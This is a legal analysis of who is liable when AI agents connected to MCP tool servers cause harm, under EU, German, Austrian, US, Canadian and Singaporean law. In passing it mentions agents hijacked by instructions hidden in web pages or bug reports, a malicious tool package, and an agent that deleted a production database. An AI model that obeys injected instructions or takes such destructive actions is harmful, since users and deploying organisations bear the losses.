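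A product is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, so a host application released in 2025 stays under the old rules. But if an update substantially changes the application, the application counts as a new product from the date of that update. Many host makers release updates every few weeks, so early cases will probably involve arguments about which update made a substantial change.

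### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a retired teacher in Munich asks an agent to tidy 20 years of family photographs. The host application calls a tool server that removes duplicates. Because of a bug, the server treats any two pictures taken in the same minute as duplicates and deletes one. The teacher loses 3,000 pictures and pays a recovery firm €1,500 to restore them.

The teacher must first show that a product caused the loss. Software counts as a product whether it runs locally or remotely, so the host application, the model and the tool server can all qualify. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so some organisations that deploy agents could count. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT doesn't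 become a manufacturer. That seems right, but a clinic that builds its own agent and uses it to treat patients might become one.

Information, however, is not a product. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of tort law in Berlin who advised the German parliament on the new rules, concludes in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) that a chatbot's badly wrong medical advice remains outside product liability even if it damages someone's health. An agent that changes the setting on an insulin pump is different, because the software's action causes the injury. Agents should therefore fall under the Directive more often than chatbots do.

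A tool server that only supplies data is harder to classify. If it returns the wrong dose and the agent sets a drug pump to that dose, its maker could argue that the server provided only information. But the EU lists live traffic data for a navigation system among the services that can be part of a product, and a dose sent to a machine looks similar.

Next, the teacher has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The bug in the photo server is a straightforward example. If the model had confused two folders instead, the claim would be harder to prove, because the Directive sets no acceptable error rate and most people know that models make mistakes. A court might then ask whether the public can expect an application that deletes files to offer a way to recover them.

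Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. Both rules count against a host maker whose only safeguard is a confirmation prompt that users stop reading and set to "Always Allow".

An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a host is defective because it is too easy to hijack, and the agent follows instructions that a stranger hid in a web page, the host's maker is liable for the full loss. The victim's own carelessness, such as failing to install a security update, can reduce the claim.

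### Which losses count

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the Directive. The Directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The table applies these rules to several cases, assuming in each that a defective product caused the loss.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
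| The teacher's photographs | Yes | Private data that cost money to restore |
| Injury to a patient whose drug dose an agent changed | Yes | Personal injury |
| The hotel's two days of lost reservations | No | Purely financial loss |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | Professional data |
| Customer records exposed by Asana's server | No | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected | No | Discrimination and lost opportunity are not covered by themselves |

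If the teacher had a free backup, they would normally have no material loss to claim for. The claim would also fail if the teacher had used the files for paid work, even occasionally, because the Directive excludes data with any professional use. For physical property, it excludes only items used exclusively for work. A freelancer could therefore claim for a damaged camera used both at work and on holiday, but not for a folder of pictures used in the same way.

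Under the professional exclusion, if a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim under the Directive but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot. Wagner calls this result absurd. The van's owner may still have a claim under ordinary German tort law, but it would usually depend on fault. Germany probably can't simply extend the Directive's protection to the van, because the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar French extension of the old rules.

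The exclusions matter for tool protocols because many agents work for businesses. Under the Directive, the companies in most of the incidents described earlier would have no claim, even if a tool was clearly at fault.

### How the victim proves the case

The teacher still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once the teacher has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This may include documents the defendant has to compile for the case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

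This gives an outsider access to some of the logs that MCP lets companies keep private. But EU law requires disclosure only by the parties to the case and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the teacher sues only the server author, she may not be able to get the host maker's record of what the model read. Suing both would help if she has a plausible claim against each.

A defendant can't disclose logs it never kept, but if EU or national law required the product to record its operation, a court can presume a defect when that function is missing. MCP's recommendation to keep logs is not a legal requirement, so ignoring it doesn't create that presumption. A server author may therefore have some incentive to keep fewer records.

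Other presumptions help the teacher when the records are poor. The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the teacher has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the teacher only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The teacher doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

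These rules make it less important to find the exact step that went wrong. If the host maker built the model and the tool into its application, the teacher can hold the host maker liable for a defect in either. The host maker would need a detailed trace mainly to recover money from its suppliers.

The manufacturer has several defences. It can try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years where this defence succeeded. It can also argue that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. For software, this argument fails if an update, a missing security update or a related service within the manufacturer's control caused the defect.

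A server author that supplies a component has another defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the host maker's instructions. In the case of the 140 closed accounts, the billing server's author could argue that the host application gave the model no way to compare the two meanings of "inactive". The defence wouldn't help the photo server's author, because that server deleted the wrong files by itself.

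If several companies are liable for the same damage, the teacher can claim the full €1,500 from any one of them (joint and several liability). That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law and their contracts. None of them can use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to the teacher. Anthropic's cap of twelve months' fees and the MIT licence's disclaimer would have no effect on such a claim, even if the teacher had accepted both.

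### Is the tool within the host maker's control?

If the server's author is bankrupt, anonymous or on another continent, the teacher needs to know whether the host maker is liable for the server's bug. That depends on whether the server is a component of the host application and whether its connection was within the host maker's control.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. A component is any item or related service integrated into or connected with a product, and a tool server that communicates with the application through MCP seems to qualify. A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. An application sold for sorting photographs would lose a function without its duplicate remover. A general assistant to which the teacher added the server might not lose a function without it, but the server could still count as a component because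 it is software.

Control is harder to interpret. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it connects or supplies a component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates to its product.

Recital 18, one of the Directive's introductory notes, weighs strongly against the view that a host maker controls every tool server its users connect just because it can update its application, as nearly every host maker can. Under the recital, a manufacturer does not consent "merely by providing for the technical possibility of integration or inter-connection", by recommending certain brands, or by failing to prohibit a component.

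The German government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is clearer on this point. It makes the manufacturer liable for a component only if the manufacturer made the connection itself or consented to a third party making it. The ability to supply updates instead affects the date at which the court assesses the product's safety. This seems the most sensible way to read the Directive too.

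#### Three ways to connect a tool

If the host maker bundles the photo server with its application, the server is within the host maker's control. The teacher can claim from the host maker and, if the author supplied the server commercially, from the author. This holds even if the server runs on the author's computers.

Suppose instead that the teacher finds the server in a public registry and types its address into the application's settings. The host maker made the connection technically possible, but it didn't choose the server and may never learn that the teacher used it. The teacher could claim compensation for a bug in the server from a commercial author, but probably not from the host maker.

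An open protocol protects the host maker from liability for every bug in other people's servers, but the host maker could still be liable for a defect in its own application. A court assessing a product's safety has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to it. The maker of an application designed to work with any tool server should expect some servers to be faulty. If the application let a server delete 3,000 files without asking or keeping a copy, the teacher could argue that the application itself was unsafe.

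A curated directory is the most difficult case. The host maker can argue that its directory is like a list of recommended brands, which recital 18 doesn't treat as consent. OpenAI could also point to its disclaimer about outside apps. But a directory often does more than recommend. OpenAI, for example, blocks new tools until it has approved them, which in ordinary language is authorising a connection.

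Another of the Directive's examples helps the teacher. If a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, it is liable for a defect in the app even if the buyer must download it from another company's website. A host maker that advertises its assistant as able to edit photographs, and directs users to one listed server to do it, is in a similar position. A host maker that offers a search page with thousands of tools is closer to a manufacturer that provides a list of brands.

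On this reasoning, a tool that the host maker has tested and approved is probably within the maker's control, especially if the maker advertises it as a feature. A tool that has only passed a quick automated screening is less likely to be. No court has yet ruled on this, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to work out when software errors lead to liability.

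Holding host makers liable for the tools they approve risks penalising careful companies. A host maker could reduce its exposure by checking less and presenting its directory as a bare list. But exempting host makers is also unattractive, because users rely on approval when deciding which tools are safe. The company that approves a tool can also remove it for everyone at once, so it is often well placed to prevent repeated harm.

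A directory operator may also be liable as a distributor or an online platform. If the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. For a platform where consumers make contracts with traders, this applies only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, provided the product. These rules could matter for tools from outside the EU, since a downloaded program may have no importer.

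### Open-source tools and small makers

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Someone who publishes the photo server on GitHub as a hobby is therefore not liable under it. Contributing code to a project does not make someone liable either.

Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. It is commercial if the supplier asks for personal data in return and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky thinks, without being entirely certain, that the exemption doesn't cover a free tool that a business offers on its own website. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a free tool server to attract customers to its paid service may well be acting commercially.

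The exemption protects the volunteer but not a company that builds the volunteer's work into a product. A host maker that bundles the free server is liable for the server's defects as if it had written the code. It usually can't recover what it pays from the volunteer, who is not liable under the Directive and has probably disclaimed liability in the licence. The table shows who would be liable under the Directive for the server's bug.

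| How the tool reaches the agent | Commercial author | Non-commercial open-source author |
|---|---|---|
| The host maker bundles it | Host maker and author | Host maker |
| The user chooses it from a curated directory | Author, and the host maker if it authorised the connection | Host maker if it authorised the connection, otherwise nobody |
| The user adds it independently | Author | Nobody |

A tool protocol leaves the clearest gap in the last cell. The teacher could install a volunteer's server in two minutes and have no claim under the Directive for harm caused by its bug. Any claim would have to rest on a defect in the host application or on other national law, such as negligence.

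The Agentic AI Foundation, which supplies the official MCP development kits, would probably be exempt, because the Directive does not normally treat supply by a non-profit organisation as commercial. If the way the kits start local servers made a host application unsafe, the victim would have a claim against the company that sold the application. This fits the view, held by some, that application developers should deal with the STDIO weakness. It also gives those developers a financial reason to press for safer kits.

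A company that builds a small commercial author's software into its product can agree not to seek repayment from the author if the software proves defective. The Directive recognises this waiver if the author was a micro or small enterprise when the software went on sale, which under EU definitions means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. The victim can still sue the author directly, because the waiver only affects what the companies owe each other.

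The waiver is voluntary, so whether a small author gets one depends on bargaining power. The author is more likely to get it from a host maker that badly wants to bundle its tool. The indemnities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's directory terms have the opposite effect to a waiver.

### Germany is ready and Austria is not

A directive generally has to become national law before one private party can use it against another. Januschewsky reports that Germany's Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026 and that it was published on 27 October. The act takes effect on 9 December and is the country's first full revision of these rules since 1989.

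In Austria, a ministry draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. If the teacher lived in Vienna and bought a new application in mid-December, Austria's 1988 law might still govern the claim. Austrian courts would have to interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they couldn't rewrite it. Januschewsky advises software makers to act as if the new rules already applied, which is prudent because Austria has little freedom to change them.

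### Security duties before anyone is harmed

A product liability claim requires damage. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates duties that apply before any damage occurs, and public authorities enforce them. It covers most software products that companies supply in the EU. Its main requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report certain security problems began on 11 September 2026.

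If a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security, but the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

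The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale, so it can apply to an MCP server released in 2025. The flaws that Alt Security demonstrated would require a report only if real attackers had used them, because a successful test by researchers does not trigger the duty.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to take care when they choose third-party components, including free software. A host maker that bundles a tool server will need to check that the server doesn't weaken the product's security. For postmark-mcp, a reasonable check might have included finding out whether Postmark had published the package.

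A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell the component's maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product. If it writes a fix, it will also have to share the relevant code with the maintainer. These duties would apply even if the two companies have no contract. For example, a host maker that fixed a flaw in an official MCP kit would have to share the fix with the kit's maintainer.

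The lighter regime for open-source stewards probably applies to the organisation behind the kits. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. Authorities can't fine it for breaching the Act. These rules encourage orderly repairs but don't require MCP's maintainers to redesign a feature they consider safe.

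The Act covers a remote service as part of a product only if the product would lose a function without it and the service was designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. The Commission addressed such services in draft guidance in March 2026. The Act would normally cover a photo tool that the host maker runs on its own computers, but usually not an independent company's remote tool server.

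Under the Product Liability Directive, the test is instead whether the host maker consented to the connection. A host maker could therefore be liable for a defect in an independent remote server that it approved, even though the server is not part of its product for security purposes. The maker would be wise to check the server.

The rules on proof connect the two laws. If a product breaches a mandatory security requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, a court can presume that the product was defective. A company that ignored its duties to choose components carefully or supply security updates would then find it harder to defend against a claim.

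The Act applies directly in every EU country, but national authorities need legal powers to enforce it. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved Germany's implementing bill on 14 October.

### When a tool exposes personal data

A person whose salary leaks through a tool server may have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though product liability law offers none. Under Article 28, a company that decides why and how to use personal data, called the controller, may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a binding contract with each. A processor needs the controller's authorisation before it involves another processor. The organisation deploying an agent could easily breach these rules if the agent sends customer records to a remote server that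 it found halfway through a task. Article 82 gives anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR a right to compensation, including for non-material harm such as distress. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions, and a controller or processor can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount and can then recover the others' shares.

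### The split over AI liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of the remaining gaps, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have relied on each country's fault-based liability law, so victims would still have needed to show that someone had acted wrongly. It would have given them access to evidence and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it.

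On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. He also pointed out that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

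The Socialists and Greens wanted new legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should meet the same standard. Van Sparrentak also wanted the rules to cover harm during development and testing. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the victim.

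Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and warned against more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken a similar view of the Act at a summit in Dublin that month. Wagner also thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposal.

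The new Directive already makes a manufacturer liable if its defective agent sets fire to somebody's house, so the comparison with a phone charger doesn't show that a new law is necessary. The case for further rules is stronger for losses the Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination and most harm to businesses. Harm during testing may be another gap, because a company can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

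Kokalari's point about competition is a reason to keep any new rules simple, but the AI Act does not solve the problem of compensation. The withdrawn proposal would have solved only part of it, because it left each country to decide which losses to compensate. It would have helped the hotel prove its case only in a country that compensates purely financial loss.

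## How does the law outside the EU treat the company that deploys an agent?

Outside the EU, courts have mostly had to apply older law to AI failures, such as negligence and the rules on acting for someone else. Under that law, the victim's first claim tends to be against the organisation that deployed the agent, which dealt with the victim and chose to use the agent. A victim usually has to prove more to make a model provider or server author pay, and may have no claim against them if the loss is purely financial.

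### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36 and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

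In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

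Rivers also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Burgess, by contrast, gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. That position is reasonable for an employee who connects a tool server to an agent, but much harder to defend for a grieving passenger who only typed a question.

The decision leaves open most questions about liability for tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a model provider or software supplier shared the blame. The chatbot also only gave advice. If an agent had sent the refund to the wrong account through a faulty payment server, the same reasoning would probably make the airline liable to its customer, but it would not settle whether the server's author had to reimburse the airline.

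The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them as evidence, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence.

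### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen job candidates. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

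American discrimination statutes apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents, meaning people or companies that act for it, not AI agents. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, even though software did the work.

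Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the employers didn't know this, they would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. But Lin dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims concern tools that put some groups at a disadvantage, whatever the vendor intended.

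The order also explains why many software makers would not be agents. An employer could use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, then send the rejections by email. Neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider would be the employer's agent, because their programs take no part in deciding whom to hire.

On that reasoning, the developer of a calendar server that books interviews for a hospital's recruitment agent is not liable. The developer of a server that scores CVs is more likely to be liable, but only if the hospital delegated part of the hiring decision to that developer. It would be odd to find such delegation if the agent picked the server from a registry without the hospital's knowledge. The order doesn't address this situation, since Workday's customers had all chosen Workday.

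#### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a further ruling in June 2026 that let claims under California's employment law continue. Lin rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is liable for its own part in the hiring.

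On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse permission for wider class claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

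Workday also argues that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from unintentional discrimination. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way, but Lin did not in the 2024 order.

If Lin accepts that the court has to examine each employer's settings separately, an applicant will need to know which feature ran on which application. Tracing a failed tool call poses much the same difficulty, and in both cases other people hold the records.

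### California rules out one defence

Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) and codified in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The prohibition changes less than it seems to. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, and the only attempt it cites is Air Canada's. A lawyers' commentary on Mondaq calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. The claimant still has to prove the case under some other rule, such as negligence.

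The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts would read the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it to protect such evidence. A defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. A host maker can therefore show that a server returned false data and ask the court to blame the server's author. It can't leave the victim with nobody to sue by arguing that the model acted on its own.

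The wording has a gap for tool servers. Suppose the car-rental businesses sued in California over PocketOS's deleted database. PocketOS used the agent, Cursor built it and Anthropic developed the model, so none of them could argue in their defence that the agent had acted on its own. Railway, the hosting company, only received the command. On a literal reading, it did not develop, modify or use the AI, so it could still make that argument, as could someone who wrote an ordinary tool server. The gap may matter little in practice, because a careless tool-server author would be liable even if the model had also made a mistake.

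Other states may go further for particular uses. Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### When does an American toolmaker have to pay?

AB 316 removes a defense but does not decide who is liable. Liability depends mainly on state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and varies from state to state. None of the lawsuits against Air Canada, Workday or Perplexity names the developer of a tool server or a protocol steward as a defendant, so the rules have to be applied to those parties by analogy. For stewards, the closest cases are those against standards bodies, such as the blood banks' association.

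#### Negligence and foreseeable misuse

According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, another analysis of the bill, a negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The law counts a cause only if it is close enough to the harm, and courts often judge this by whether the harm was foreseeable.

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact sequence of events. The developer of a server that deletes files may never have imagined an agent confusing folders called "archive" and "archive-old", but can easily foresee that some agent will eventually delete the wrong thing. A delay or a recycle bin would be a reasonable precaution if it added little burden. The argument for liability is weaker against the developer of a server that only reads the weather, even if an agent uses the forecast to decide to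 open a dam.

Makers must also expect some misuse of their products. They can still be liable for harm from a stranger's crime if they should have guarded against that kind of crime. Researchers showed in 2025 how instructions hidden in a bug report could hijack an agent, and the NSA has since published security guidance for MCP. A host maker would now struggle to persuade a court that such an attack was unforeseeable. A server author has a better excuse, because the tool call doesn't show that a stranger wrote the instruction.

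#### Is software a product?

As in the EU, strict product liability applies only to products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law that courts may choose to follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other items count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services are excluded.

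Courts have reached different results for software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a woman sued the foundation behind a risk-scoring formula that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A released man had killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the formula was not a product under the state's law, because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially, and because information and guidance are not products.

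In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The federal trial court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

A server that a company sells as a download looks most like a product. A remote server looks more like a service, and one that only supplies data looks like information. The same tool could therefore fall under different rules depending on where it runs, a distinction that would make little sense to someone it injures. The EU avoided part of this problem by naming software as a product in its Directive. In the United States, a volunteer who isn't in the business of distributing software would probably not face strict liability even if the software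 counted as a product, but could still face a negligence claim.

#### The rule for makers of components

If a court treats a tool server as a product, the server may be a component of a larger product. Under Section 5 of the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable in two cases. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

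A company that sells a sound component and leaves the design to the buyer is not normally liable for what the buyer builds. Otherwise, a screw maker would have to study the engineering of every machine that uses its screws. In 1996 a US federal appeals court used similar reasoning to rule that DuPont was not liable for harmful jaw implants that another company had made with its Teflon. Teflon was safe in many other uses, and DuPont had not designed the implant.

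The table applies section 5 to four tool servers, assuming that software is a product and that the victim suffered injury or property damage.

| Tool server | Defective in itself? | Did its author help to integrate it? | Is the author likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts drug doses and gets the units wrong | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes |
| Deletes exactly the file that the agent names, but the agent names the wrong one | Probably not | No | Probably not |
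| Works correctly, but another server uses the same word differently | Probably not, unless its description was too vague to be safe | No | Probably not |
| Works correctly, but its author helped a hospital software company connect it to a drug pump in an unsafe way | No | Yes | Yes, if the combined product is defective |

A general-purpose server is close to the ideal case for the component maker's defence, because its author publishes it for everyone, doesn't know which applications will use it and has no say in their design. Making a component to a buyer's specification is not by itself substantial participation, so adding the labels that Anthropic's directory requires should not defeat the defence. An author who also supplies "skills" to guide the agent through a whole task is in a weaker position, particularly if the author worked on them with one host maker.

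The same rule can protect a model provider that sells access to a general model and leaves customers to build on it, but it did not protect Google at the early stage of *Garcia*. The court let the claim continue because the mother alleged that Google had supplied a component of the chatbot and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The case settled before she had to prove this.

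Section 5 is written for cases in which someone assembles the parts and sells the result. With a tool protocol, the deploying organisation may assemble the parts for its own use and sell nothing. If two sound servers cause an injury in combination, neither server's author is likely to be strictly liable, and the organisation may not be either if it is not a seller. The victim would then have to show that the organisation was negligent in connecting the servers or that the host application was defective.

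A claim against the host maker might draw on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case about asbestos on Navy ships. The manufacturers had delivered the ships' equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos later. The Court held that such a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires the added part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime law. Host applications also rarely require a particular server, so the comparison works best where the maker advertises a function that only one outside server can perform.

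#### Losses that are only financial

Even a clearly careless toolmaker may owe the hotel nothing. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant who has no contract with the defendant usually can't recover financial loss in negligence or product liability unless they also suffered an injury or damage to their own property.

The leading example is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court rejected the company's claim against the dock because the company did not own the ship and had no contract with the dock. The hotel is in much the same position. It did not own the deleted repository, and it lost income because somebody else's system stopped working.

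The rule exists because financial losses spread widely. The hotel's guests may have cancelled restaurant tables, and the restaurant may have sent its waiters home. If everyone in that chain could sue, one mistaken deletion might lead to claims far out of proportion to the carelessness. California's Supreme Court relied on this concern in 2019 when it rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove residents from their homes.

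New Jersey is more willing to allow claims for lost business. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), its Supreme Court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical fire at a nearby rail yard forced it to leave its terminal. The railway had particular reason to foresee harm to that airline. A server author who has never heard of the hotel could probably defeat a similar claim, but the company that runs the booking service would probably find that harder because it knows which hotels depend on it.

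Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but the claim succeeded because Canada, like many American states, makes an exception for negligent misrepresentation, which protects people who reasonably rely on information that someone supplied to guide them. The exception helps a customer who asked a company's chatbot a question, but it does little for the hotel, which didn't ask for any information. American courts also have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property, which could decide a claim by the repository's owner.

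These rules, more than any theory about AI, are why the first claim is made against the deploying organisation. A business that has lost only money will normally have to sue the company it has a contract with, but a patient with a physical injury can also sue companies further up the supply chain.

### Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore has addressed agents directly, but with advice rather than liability rules. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they define who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside vendors.

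The framework expects organisations to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The May revision also distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a particular system or application on it. This distinction helps when one company runs the agent platform and another sells the recruitment agent. End users have responsibilities too, but the deploying organisation must first tell them what the agent can do and which data it can access.

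The framework treats tool suppliers largely as a risk for the deploying organisation to manage. It names MCP and warns about untrusted servers whose code steals the user's data. It advises organisations to consider who maintains the outside systems an agent can reach, and how much the organisation itself can see and control when another company runs the agent. It also advises them to limit the agent's tools before relying on people to supervise it.

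In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, set such a limit by sorting its internal IT requests according to how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and work on live systems. A rule like that would have kept PocketOS's agent away from the production database if the software had enforced it.

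The framework is not binding, so it can't make a server author sign a contract or pay a victim. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance that recommends measures, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide. A Singapore court might still consult it when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, so ignoring it could make a negligence claim harder to defend. This risk is greatest for organisations that deploy agents, because most of the advice is for them.

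### Competing bills in the US Congress

Two proposals made in Washington in 2025 would affect the first claim in opposite ways. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, settling the argument over whether AI software counts as one. Victims could sue a developer for an unsafe design or a missing warning. A deploying organisation would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

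The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish how their systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for using the system with care, so the client's claim would mainly be against the deployer.

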